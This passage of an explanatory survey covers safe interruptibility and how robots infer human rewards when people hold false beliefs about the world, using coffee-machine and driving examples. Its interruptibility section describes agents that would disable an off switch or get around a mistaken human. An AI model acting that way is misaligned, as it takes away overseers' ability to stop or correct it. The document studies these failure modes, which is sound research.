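Robots that record only their own actions fail the second condition, even with Q-learning. Suppose two robots receive a reward of 1 if they lift a tray together, and the first can receive 0.5 by wiping the counter alone. If someone stops the second robot 90% of the time, the first robot's attempts to lift the tray succeed only 10% of the time. Because it doesn't record the second robot's actions, it treats the failures as part of the task and switches to wiping. Recording the action it actually executed doesn't help, because it did execute the lift.

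El Mhamdi and colleagues' solution is to signal to every robot when anyone has been interrupted, and to have the robots discard those steps. This restores the second condition in their model, where the decision to interrupt depends on what has happened before the step and not on its result. (One of their two schedules for κ appears to be too fast. It uses the mth root of the number of visits, for m robots, but the proof needs the 2mth root, which matches Orseau and Armstrong's schedule when m is 1.)

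Discarding steps can otherwise bias what the robots learn about the world. Suppose the espresso machine leaks on one press in five, and someone hits the stop button whenever she sees water. If she sees every leak and the robots discard those steps, their remaining data will contain no leaks. If she sees only half the leaks, the leak rate in the remaining data will be about 11%.

### Indifference and deference

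How much a deferring robot values its switch depends on the human. In the guest-house example, a robot that was 90% sure of the button gained 1.56 by asking an informed guest, so it would give up anything less than that to keep the switch working. With a human who probably had the buttons the wrong way round, Δ was −2.4, and the robot would have given up as much as 2.4 to get around her. An indifferent robot would give up nothing in either case.

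Safe interruptibility protects a human even if she misunderstands the machine. Its definition covers every rule for when to interrupt, including one based on false beliefs about the dynamics, and the robot doesn't need to trust her judgment. The protection also doesn't weaken as the robot becomes more certain of her preferences, whereas under the off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that is certain of the action's value has no positive reason to defer.

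However, an indifferent robot has no reason to ask before it acts or to keep the switch working. If the button in the gridworld had been on the shortest route to the goal, an agent indifferent to interruptions would have stepped on it and disabled them, even though it gained nothing from disabling them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with and that operate outside its reasoning. Indifference does not meet this standard of interruptibility, because it removes a motive for tampering but leaves the agent able to tamper.

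An indifferent robot also plans badly for interruptions it could foresee. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that someone switches off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. People would want it to prepare, for instance by not starting to descale the espresso machine at 1:55, but a robot that plans as though nobody will ever interrupt it would start anyway. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

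The robot also learns nothing from the reason for a stop. If a person stops it because water is leaking behind the machine, out of its camera's view, a Q-learning robot records the forced action and goes back to the machine the next morning. If the designers left leaks out of the reward, it will do so every morning. A deferring robot would treat the person's decision as evidence about the dynamics. One could try to combine the two, with a robot that learns from each press but leaves future presses out of its plans. It would then avoid the machine because of the leak, not the button. But presses can also mislead such a robot, at least until it has tested the machine for itself, so it would again matter whether the person pressing the button understands the machine.

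## Why behaviour does not separate wants from beliefs about the world

A woman drives to work by the long road every morning, although there is a shorter one. She may dislike the short road because it is steep, or she may wrongly think that it is closed. Both explanations predict the same journeys, so a robot that watched her drive to work for a year could not tell which was true. The difference matters if the robot takes over the driving, because it should keep to the long road if she dislikes the short one, but take the short road if she is only mistaken.

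Most methods of inferring a reward assume that the person knows the true dynamics. Without that assumption, even unlimited data on her choices may not be enough to determine whether they are explained by what she wants or by what she believes about the world.

### Two buttons and one product

The two-button espresso machine gives the simplest case. A woman believes that the left button makes frothed milk with probability p₁ and the right button with probability p₂, and that either button otherwise makes black coffee. Frothed milk is worth r_G to her and black coffee r_B, whichever button made it. She therefore expects p₁r_G + (1 − p₁)r_B from the left button and p₂r_G + (1 − p₂)r_B from the right, and the difference is (p₁ − p₂)(r_G − r_B). If she is Boltzmann-rational, then

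log [Pr(left) / Pr(right)] = β(p₁ − p₂)(r_G − r_B).

A larger β here means fewer mistakes, which is the usual convention in reward inference but the opposite of the convention in the off-switch formula. Her belief gap is p₁ − p₂, and her reward gap is r_G − r_B.

By counting her presses, the robot can learn the left-hand side as precisely as it likes, but it learns nothing else. If she presses the left button nine times in ten, the log-odds are about 2.2. With β = 1, each of these people would do that:

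| Belief gap | Reward gap | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.75 | Likes frothed milk and is fairly sure the left button makes it |
| 0.4 | 5.5 | Likes frothed milk twice as much and is half as sure |
| −0.8 | −2.75 | Prefers black coffee and has the buttons the wrong way round |

Doubling the reward gap and halving the belief gap does not change the behaviour the robot observes. If the robot confuses the first two people, it will still make the right drink, but it may misjudge how much trouble the drink is worth. For example, if fetching fresh milk reduces reward by 4, the robot should fetch it only for the second person. Reversing the signs of both gaps also leaves the observed behaviour unchanged, but a robot that confuses these two cases will make the wrong drink.

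A person who tastes her coffee would presumably discover within a few mornings that she had the buttons the wrong way round. The driver never goes near the short road, so she has no chance to discover her mistake. False beliefs probably last longest about the options people avoid, and people's behaviour also gives the robot the least evidence about those options.

A robot that assumes a particular belief gap will divide by it to find the reward gap. With β known, the result is

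inferred reward gap = true reward gap × (her belief gap / assumed belief gap).

If the robot assumes 0.8 and the truth is 0.72, its estimate is 10% too small. If the truth is −0.8, its estimate has the wrong sign. The sign is also wrong if the robot assumes 0.01 and the truth is −0.01, which takes an error of only 0.01 about each button. A small error about her beliefs can therefore change the estimate slightly or reverse its sign, depending on how different she thinks the two actions are.

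### Any error in the dynamics, however small

Two groups of researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much such errors matter in general. Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, for rewards R(s, a, s′) that can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

Such rewards allow an operation that Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution under the dynamics T if, for every state and action,

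Σ T(s′ | s, a)·R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)·R₂(s, a, s′),

where the sums run over next states. If someone believes that a button makes frothed milk half the time, she will value a press at 5 whether frothed milk is worth 10 and black coffee 0, or the reverse, or each is worth 5. If the button really makes frothed milk nine times in ten, a press is worth 9, 1 or 5 respectively.

Redistribution is one of three changes to a reward that never alter how it ranks policies. The others are multiplication by a positive constant and *potential shaping*, which moves reward earlier or later by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order under T exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

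The measure of error in the 2024 theorem, the *STARC distance*, ignores all three changes. To compute it:

1. For each reward, find the smallest reward (in Euclidean length) that differs from it only by redistribution and potential shaping.
2. Divide each result by its length, unless that is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate call a distance of 0.5 very large and nearly orthogonal, but by their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle gives about 0.71. Even so, 0.5 is a very poor guarantee, because a reward under which every policy is equally good is also at distance 0.5 from any reward that ranks some policies above others.

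The theorem covers every behavioural model that redistribution leaves unchanged, including perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality. Suppose the robot assumes that the person plans with dynamics T₁, but she plans with T₂. If T₁ and T₂ differ at all, the robot cannot guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between its inferred reward and the true one. This holds for any dynamics T₃ used to measure that distance.

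The proof starts from the fact that T₃ cannot equal both T₁ and T₂. If T₃ differs from T₂, there is a reward R† that averages zero for every action under T₂ but not under T₃. The person is then indifferent between all policies under both R† and −R†, so she behaves identically in both cases. Under T₃, however, the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders and are at distance 1. The robot infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be at least 0.5 from R† or from −R†. If T₃ equals T₂, the same argument applies to T₁, the dynamics in the robot's own model.

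Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around. If the floor is dry, the agent moves where it intends. If the floor is slippery, an attempt to move right is equally likely to take the agent right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward could give 1 for each of these three results, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If moves to the left get the same values with the signs reversed, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right on the slippery floor, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for up or down. On a dry floor, the first reward gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1. If a person believes the floor is slippery, a robot cannot learn from her behaviour which of the two rewards she has, but it will need to know which one to help her on a dry floor.

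The person's mistake causes this problem even if the robot knows exactly what she believes. A robot told that she plans for a slippery floor still could not distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude more generally that a reward inferred under one set of dynamics comes with no guarantee under any other. By contrast, an error about β changes the size of the inferred reward but not how that reward ranks policies.

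### How much of this depends on the worst case

The theorem requires a guarantee for every possible reward, so the robot fails if even one pair of very different rewards leads to the same behaviour. Such pairs may matter little in practice when the person's error is small. Suppose a woman believes that a machine makes frothed milk 50% of the time and black coffee otherwise, but the true figure for frothed milk is 51%. Coffee from the kettle is worth 0 to her. If frothed milk is worth 1 and black coffee −1, she is indifferent between the machine and the kettle, and she is also indifferent if those two values are swapped. The two rewards rank the options in opposite orders under the true dynamics, so their distance is 1, but a robot that confuses them loses only 0.02 per cup.

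The same error would do more harm only if her tastes were extreme. If she thinks a cup from the machine is worth 1 more than one from the kettle, she can be wrong about which is better only if black coffee is worth over 100 more to her than frothed milk. The STARC distance discards the size of the reward in its second step, so it treats the trivial and extreme cases alike. That is reasonable if the robot might later optimise the inferred reward in a setting where the difference matters, but it makes the theorem sound more alarming than the error would be in many household settings.

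Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid the problem. The two-button example already contains such a restriction, because a drink has the same value whichever button made it. With only two drinks, a robot that knows her (nonzero) belief gap can then find her reward gap exactly. Even if the true reward has only a 95% chance of belonging to a restricted set, the guarantee holds with at least that probability, provided that the robot's model is robust within the set and the robot picks a reward from the set whenever one fits. It is hard to choose a set that excludes the awkward pairs and still contains the true reward.

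A different reply is that the robot may not need the right reward if it only has to behave well. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that observes how often an expert visits each state. The learner then picks the most random policy that matches these frequencies in its own environment, whose dynamics differ from the expert's. Rewards depend only on the state, because the right action for a goal in one environment may be wrong in another.

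Viano and colleagues prove that, compared with a learner whose expert worked in the same environment, this learner loses at most

γ·R_max·d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward and d is the largest total difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities. They show that this bound is tight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 90d, and no policy can earn more than 10. A machine that froths 51% of the time instead of 50% gives d = 0.02 and a loss of at most 1.8. Once the two chances differ by about 6 percentage points, the bound is above 10 and guarantees nothing.

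The learner may also have no policy that visits each state as often as the expert does. Someone with a reliable machine is in the state "has good coffee" more often than anyone could be with a machine that fails half the time. Viano and colleagues give a condition under which such a policy exists, and they propose a more robust algorithm designed for the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own, because these may include the expert's. They report that it performed more steadily than the standard method in small and continuous environments.

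Viano and colleagues' bound limits the loss in performance but does not establish whether the inferred reward is correct, so it does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem. It also does not directly cover a mistaken human, because their expert knows her own environment and acts optimally there. The driver who thinks the short road is closed plans with false dynamics but drives on the real roads, so the states she visits reflect both. A robot that closely matched those states would reproduce her detour.

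### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too start with a negative result. For any finite set of recorded actions in a world with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the robot's model but whose reward is far from the one the robot infers. This person has a special liking for actions in tiny intervals around the ones the robot recorded. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

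They then assume that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameter θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Each action then points to a single range of rewards. Under this assumption, which they call strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in θ is at most (2/c)·D. Here D measures how far the robot's model of the person is from her actual behaviour, averaged over the states she visits. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.)

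For a person with a false internal dynamics model, they also prove that

D ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·Δ_P / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and Δ_P is the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities she believes and those the robot assumes she believes. The error in the inferred reward therefore shrinks to zero as the robot's picture of her beliefs improves, which Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out as a general guarantee.

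The constant c explains much of the disagreement. In the two-button example with β = 1, c can be at most (p₁ − p₂)²/4. If p₁ and p₂ differ by 0.8, the factor 2/c can be as low as 12.5. If they differ by 0.01, the factor is at least 80,000, and a tiny error about each button can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. Log-concavity excludes situations in which her behaviour hardly depends on her reward. Skalse and Abate's proof uses exactly those situations, since a person with reward R† is indifferent to everything.

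The assumption can fail in ordinary problems too. In Hong and colleagues' example of a three-by-three grid, going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up supports two separate ranges for the reward. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward, which Skalse and Abate argue is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also object to the Euclidean measure of error. Reward gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close by that measure, but the better drink is different in each case.

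Hong and colleagues tested their predictions on a simulated person who underestimates risk. On three small grids, a goal was worth 3, a nearer waypoint was worth 1, and lava was worth nothing. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The person believed that slipping was rarer, so she headed for the goal more boldly than she should have. The robot tried to infer how much she valued the goal, but it assumed that she knew the true risk, so it would take her boldness as a sign that she valued the goal more than she did. Errors in the inferred value grew with her error about slipping, but small differences between her behaviour and the robot's model of it led only to small errors in the inferred reward.

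The evidence that errors stay small comes mainly from the simulations, because the formal bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 4 and the discount factor of 0.98 used on the grids, the bound allows D to be as large as 100,000·Δ_P.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from a simulated pilot who misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the robot models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions. The error in the inferred position was smaller when the model contained more of the human policy.

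These tests favoured the robot in two ways. It had to infer only one number and was given the meaning of that number, which severely restricts the possible rewards. Hong and colleagues also improved the models of the real players by mixing in the correct answer. A designer who has to guess how to improve a model of human beliefs could fix one mistake and leave another that had been cancelling it out. For example, if someone overestimates how often both a machine and the kettle work, the two errors partly cancel out in her choice between them, so a model that accounts for only one of them can make the inferred reward worse.

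### Learning the reward and the behavioural model together

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied whether a robot could learn a person's wants, beliefs and habits together by searching for the simplest combination that fits the data. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, they prove that a learner that gets a single stream of data and prefers explanations that are simple overall always has degenerate solutions available.

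Such solutions are easy to find for the woman at the espresso machine. She may be perfectly rational and want only to press the buttons exactly as she does. She may hate pressing them that way and always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and press them only out of habit. All three explanations fit every press, but none helps the robot decide which coffee to make.

A preference for simplicity doesn't eliminate these stories. Any complete explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it needs about as much information as a bare description of that behaviour. The degenerate stories are almost no longer than that description. The true story, in which she likes frothed milk, has a false belief about one button and is sometimes careless, may well be longer than the degenerate ones.

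The product example is a much milder version of the same problem. It fixes how wants and beliefs lead to actions and leaves only the wants and beliefs themselves unknown, but the robot can still get her tastes backwards. Seeing her press the same buttons more times doesn't help. The robot needs either an assumption about what she wants or believes, or a different kind of data. For beliefs about the world, such data are often easy to get, because the robot can change what she knows.

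### What behaviour under several dynamics identifies

The robot could put two finished cups on the table, one with frothed milk and one black, and let her choose. She knows that reaching for a cup will get her that cup, so her belief gap is 1. The three people in the table above behaved identically at the machine, but with β = 1 they would take the frothed milk about 94%, 99.6% and 6% of the time.

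The robot can also use the two experiments to infer what she believes about the buttons. If she is equally careful in both places, β cancels out, and dividing her log-odds at the machine by her log-odds at the table gives p₁ − p₂. So the robot can learn her wants at the table, where it knows her beliefs, and then use them to infer her beliefs about the machine. This works only if her wants are the same in both places and she isn't indifferent between the drinks.

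With more drinks, the robot needs more comparisons. For k possible outcomes, the log-odds between two actions are

β Σ (p₁(s′) − p₂(s′))·r(s′),

where the sum runs over outcomes. Each comparison gives one linear equation for the values r(s′). Since the differences in probability always sum to zero, the robot can find the values only up to an added constant, and up to the unknown factor β. To do so, it needs k − 1 comparisons in which her beliefs differ in independent ways. A single machine may not provide them, however long the robot watches, whereas a second machine with different known dynamics may supply the missing ones.

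This also works over many steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for rewards that depend only on the state and action. Such rewards cannot be redistributed across next states, but potential shaping still makes them ambiguous, and its effect on them depends on T. A change to the reward that leaves her behaviour the same under one set of dynamics will therefore often change it under another. In the maze experiments of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the robot used this kind of variation by unlocking different doors.

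All of this requires the robot to know what she believes in each environment. If her beliefs are unknown every time, each new machine adds an unknown along with an equation. Someone with the opposite tastes who mistakenly believes every machine works in reverse would behave identically on all of them.

The robot can still learn about her beliefs and rewards if her beliefs follow the same rule in every environment. Hong and colleagues describe a person with an illusion of control, who raises every true probability to a power n and rescales the results to sum to 1. If n is 1, she is accurate, and if it is large, she treats likely outcomes as nearly certain. Suppose the right button makes frothed milk half the time and the left button makes it with a probability q that the robot can vary. When q rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the log-odds that she presses left grow by a factor of 4 if n = 1 and about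 2.5 if n = 2. The robot can therefore find n from this factor, then use n to calculate her reward gap multiplied by β.

Even here, a negative n together with the opposite tastes would fit her behaviour just as well. To rule this out, the robot has to assume that her beliefs at least lean towards the truth. That is plausible if she has used the machine, but much less so if she has only heard about it.

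The robot could put up a sign telling the driver that the short road is open. If she starts taking that road, she had avoided it because she falsely believed it was closed. If she keeps taking the long road, she may dislike the short one or not believe the sign.

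## Methods for estimating what a person believes about the dynamics

A road sign is a good test when the robot already suspects that the driver thinks the road is closed, but many false beliefs are harder to state. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic psychology study which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. Someone who steers a machine on that basis could not easily explain her mistake. The robot would have to use her actions to estimate her internal dynamics model, written T_H here to distinguish it from the true dynamics T.

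A person's wants and her beliefs about the dynamics can explain the same actions, so every method for estimating those beliefs needs extra information to tell the two apart. The methods differ mainly in what information they use.

### Three unknowns at once

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the reward R, the person's believed dynamics T_H and the real dynamics T as three unknowns. The data are recordings of states, actions and next states. Each recorded step has probability

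π(a | s; R, T_H) · T(s′ | s, a),

where π is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational person. The algorithm starts from a rough estimate of the dynamics based on the recorded transitions. It then works out the value of each action, the resulting action probabilities, and how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the whole recording. It changes the parameters in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats.

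The log-probability is the sum of a part that contains only T and a part that contains R and T_H. So if T_H can differ freely from T, the robot learns nothing about T_H from the recorded transitions. At the coffee machine, the robot could learn what the left button makes by counting cups, but from the woman's presses it could still infer only the product of her belief gap and her reward gap.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator knows the true dynamics, so that T_H = T. The demonstrator is a simulated traveller crossing a grid based on a satellite image, where a move succeeds 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Under this assumption, her choices are evidence about the dynamics as well as about what she wants. If she keeps walking round the forest, the robot can infer that the forest is hard to cross without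 seeing her try. The method estimated the transition probabilities more accurately than counting observed transitions did. It also needed far fewer recordings than two existing methods to predict the traveller's behaviour well, and its estimates carried over better to a second satellite image.

This works because the simulated traveller knew the terrain. If a robot assumed T_H = T for the driver who wrongly thinks the short road is closed, it might conclude that the road is closed.

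### Tasks with known rewards

Reddy and colleagues instead first estimate T_H from the person's behaviour in tasks where the robot knows what she is trying to do. They then use that estimate to infer what she wants in new tasks. Suppose the robot asks the woman for frothed milk and knows that her reward gap is 2.75. If β is 1 and she presses the left button nine times in ten, her belief gap must be 0.8. This rules out the explanation that she prefers black coffee and has the buttons the wrong way round.

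In a longer task, her choices depend on everything she expects to happen later. Reddy and colleagues assume that she chooses action a with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where

Q(s, a) = Σ T_H(s′ | s, a)·[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Together these make up the *soft Bellman equation*, which is "soft" because V takes every action into account instead of only the best one.

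A standard method of learning dynamics would fit a model to the next states in the recording, but that would give the robot T. The next states that she expected are not in the data. The algorithm of Reddy and colleagues, *inverse soft Q-learning*, gets at them indirectly:

1. Give each training task i its own value function Q_i, and give all the tasks one common model T_H.
2. Define the error δ_i(s, a) as the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation for task i, with the known reward R_i.
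3. Adjust every Q_i and T_H together to minimize

−Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2)·Σ δ_i(s, a)².

The first sum covers the actions she took, and the second covers all states and actions. The constant ρ sets the weight on the errors.

The first term only requires Q_i to reproduce her actions. Values of 2.2 for the left button and 0 for the right would match her pressing left nine times in ten, whatever she believed. The second term requires these values to follow from the known reward and T_H, so T_H has to change until they do. The robot also avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate T_H. In a world with continuous states, Reddy and colleagues apply the second term only to a random sample of states and actions, and assume that she expects one definite result from each action.

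The algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but learning the correct beliefs was then reportedly usually too difficult. Both the scale and the direction of the known reward matter, because doubling the assumed reward gap would halve the estimated belief gap.

### Why one task is not enough

Even when the robot knows the person's reward, her actions may fit many different beliefs about the dynamics. If she only ever heads for one target, the robot could explain her actions by supposing that she expects each of them to take her straight there. Training tasks with different targets rule this out, because she cannot expect pressing the same button in the same place to take her straight to all of them.

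Suppose a person is moving about a grid with four buttons and has the labels mixed up. She could believe any of 24 assignments of the buttons to the four directions. If the target is to her right and she presses "left", six assignments remain. If she then presses "down" for a target above her, two remain, and her press for a target in a third direction leaves only one. She would make some careless errors in practice, so the robot would need to see more than one press for each direction.

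Reddy and colleagues also propose a prior that ties her beliefs to reality, the *action intent prior*:

T_H(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_int)·f(a_int | s, a),

where the sum runs over actions a_int and f is the probability that she means a_int when she does a. She can be wrong about which action has which effect, but she can't expect an effect that no action has. On a 7 × 7 grid with four actions, this reduces the table the robot has to learn from 9,604 entries to 784. It would also exclude some real mistakes. A driver who expects to meet a barrier on the short road is expecting a state that no action will produce.

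Reddy and colleagues tested both ideas on a simulated person in such a grid, where any of the 49 cells could be the target. They recorded 1,000 attempts for each training task. The estimate of her beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. Her beliefs were much easier to learn when she had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere than when the mix-up varied from place to place. The action intent prior helped in the first case, but its effect was inconsistent in the second.

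In another simulation, the person steered an object with the arrow keys as if the keys set its velocity and there were no inertia. The keys actually set its acceleration, so the object kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. The algorithm correctly recovered her belief.

They also checked whether knowing T_H helps the robot infer a new reward. On the grid, they gave the learned T_H to a standard reward-inference method and measured how much true reward a policy based on the inferred reward would earn. The method did well with the learned T_H but badly when it assumed that the person knew the true dynamics. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that learned R and T_H together, without assuming T_H = T, did better than chance but much worse than inverse soft Q-learning.

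### Doing what she meant

Once the robot has estimated T_H, it can help without knowing the person's reward. In *internal-to-real transfer*, it works out what she expected her action to do and then chooses the action that will really do it. If she does a^H in state s, the robot carries out the action a that minimizes

D( T_H(· | s, a^H) ‖ T(· | s, a) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare behavioural models.

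Suppose the woman believes that the left button makes frothed milk 90% of the time, but it really does so 20% of the time and the right button does so 60% of the time. When she presses left, the divergence is about 1.15 for the left button and 0.23 for the right, so the robot presses right without needing to know that she likes frothed milk.

This treats her intention as the next state she expects to reach, so it corrects only mistakes about the immediate effect of an action. The driver who wrongly thinks the short road is closed turns onto the long road and expects to end up on it, so the robot would take her there.

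The robot also has to know T. Reddy and colleagues assume that it does, or that it has learned T separately. Suppose the woman is right about the buttons and the robot has them the wrong way round. Even if the robot estimates her beliefs perfectly, it will see that they differ from its own, override her press, and make the wrong drink. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it would need to be fairly sure of its own model before replacing her actions, especially if one of them was pressing an off switch.

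### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then tested transfer on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. The player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The flags can be in any of nine places, and each place is a separate training task. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Reddy and colleagues varied which came first so that practice would not favour either condition.

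The researchers could run the game's physics but had no formula for it, so they drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and represented a player's belief as a probability distribution over these settings. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters, so they searched over it alone and left the rest at their true values. The best fit was a game slower than the real one, with smaller forces and gentler motion. This agrees with the researchers' impression that people played as if they underestimated gravity.

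With assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The lander's average speed fell by 30%. Players also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, because they could switch between thrusters quickly enough to keep the lander steady. They rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
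|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

The difference on the second statement was not statistically significant. Although the robot replaced many of the players' actions, they felt that it did what they intended much more often than the unassisted game did.

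The results are good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that it works because the robot learned what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues had no direct measure of anyone's beliefs, so they infer the accuracy of the learned model from the success of the assistance. But a slower lander is easier to fly whatever the pilot thinks about gravity. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly might also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that some people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because planning with the real one is too hard. An assistant that only damped the lander's motion would have been a useful comparison.

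To assist each player, the robot used a model of belief learned from earlier players' unassisted rounds rather than from that player's own. Reddy and colleagues then checked that a model fitted to the player's own rounds was the same. So the players shared one mistake, which a single number could describe. Reddy and colleagues' models of belief in continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and they write that adding more would require a better way of restricting the possible beliefs.

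### A prior on how accurate her beliefs are

Often the robot can't set the person tasks with known rewards. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate R and T_H together, but prefer beliefs that fit what has actually happened. They look for the R and T_H that maximize the average over the recorded steps of

log π(a | s; R, T_H) + λ·log T_H(s′ | s, a).

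The second term comes from Wei and colleagues' prior, and λ represents how accurate they assume the demonstrator's model is. Without this term, the robot can explain a frequently chosen action equally well by a high reward or by what they call "falsely optimistic dynamics". They claim only that the prior reduces this ambiguity "to some extent".

They demonstrate the problem on a 5 × 5 grid where a simulated expert walks from one corner to the opposite one. The true reward gives the goal corner a weight of 1 and every other cell 0. With λ = 0.001, the estimated reward gave the goal only 0.21 and spread much of the rest over distant cells. The expert's estimated beliefs also included diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow, and most of these pointed towards the goal. With λ = 0.5, the goal received 0.43, nearly all the remaining weight was close to it, and there were fewer diagonal moves.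 Raising λ to 10 changed the estimated reward little further.

The expert in this test had accurate beliefs, so a prior in favour of accuracy could only help. Suppose instead that the woman likes frothed milk and presses the left button for it, but nine of her ten presses produce black coffee. She may have mixed up the buttons, or she may know what they do and prefer black coffee. The two explanations fit her presses equally well, but her beliefs are accurate only in the second. With λ = 0.5, the prior multiplies the odds of the second explanation, which is false, by 9⁴, or 6,561.

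For λ between 0 and 1, using this prior amounts to assuming that she has learned from a fraction λ of the results the robot saw. That assumption is sensible if she drinks the coffee herself, but not if she makes it for a colleague who takes it away without comment.

The data also cannot inform the prior where no results were recorded, such as on the road the driver never takes. Wei and colleagues show that when λ is large, their method in effect assumes the worst dynamics compatible with the data in such places. The robot might therefore infer that the driver expects the short road to be bad, which would be right if she thinks it is closed but wrong if she merely dislikes hills.

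This pessimism is useful for Wei and colleagues' purpose because it stops a robot from relying on parts of its model that it has never tested. Their algorithms performed best on six of nine standard combinations of simulated walking robots and datasets, and nearly best on two others. These tests measured how well the robots moved, not whether T_H matched anyone's beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave priors suited to mistaken human demonstrators to future work. They also cite a 2020 paper by Gong and Zhang on reward learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics, among a group of studies whose domains they describe as simple and highly constrained.

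### Searching a family of possible agents

Neuroscientists want to know what an animal believes as well as what it wants, and they can't give an animal instructions. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that the animal behaves rationally according to its own, possibly flawed, model of the world. They describe such an animal as "rational but not optimal". Their method, *inverse rational control*, allows for the fact that the animal sees the world imperfectly and that the experimenter doesn't know what it saw:

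1. Write down a family of models in which a few parameters determine the reward, the dynamics and the noise in the animal's senses.
2. Train a neural network to act well under every model in the family, with the parameters as an extra input. This takes a long time, but has to happen only once.
3. Guess some parameters, and use them to sample what the animal might have seen and believed at each step of a recording.
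4. Adjust the parameters to make its recorded actions more probable given those samples, and return to step 3 until they settle.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on a task in which an animal moves through a virtual landscape to catch a firefly. The firefly blinks once and disappears, and the landscape has no landmarks, so the animal has to use the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far it has gone. The estimated parameters closely matched the true ones.

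Restricting the family of models makes it possible to separate the animal's wants from its beliefs here. Fireflies appear in random places, and one set of parameters has to explain the animal's behaviour on every trial. For example, an animal that overestimates its own speed should stop short, and by more when the firefly is farther away. A weak desire for the reward would not obviously produce that pattern. Kwon and colleagues show that their method recovers both wants and beliefs in this task, but they do not prove that it works for every family of models, and it fails for the two-button coffee machine.

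Their "animals" were also simulated agents that belonged to the family. If a real animal did not belong to it, the method would still return the member that behaved most like the animal.

### Learning about beliefs by giving advice

An assistant may have to learn someone's wants and biases while it is already helping her with a problem that neither of them has seen before. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, design an assistant that only gives advice, in the form of suggested actions. The person first thinks of an action a of her own and then considers the suggestion a′. She switches to it with probability

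1 / (1 + exp(−β·(Q(a′) − Q(a)))),

where Q is the value of an action according to her own beliefs. Her response is evidence about both her reward and her biases, and the assistant plans its advice with this in mind. A suggestion that every kind of person would accept teaches it little. One that optimists would accept and pessimists would reject may be worth making partly for what it reveals.

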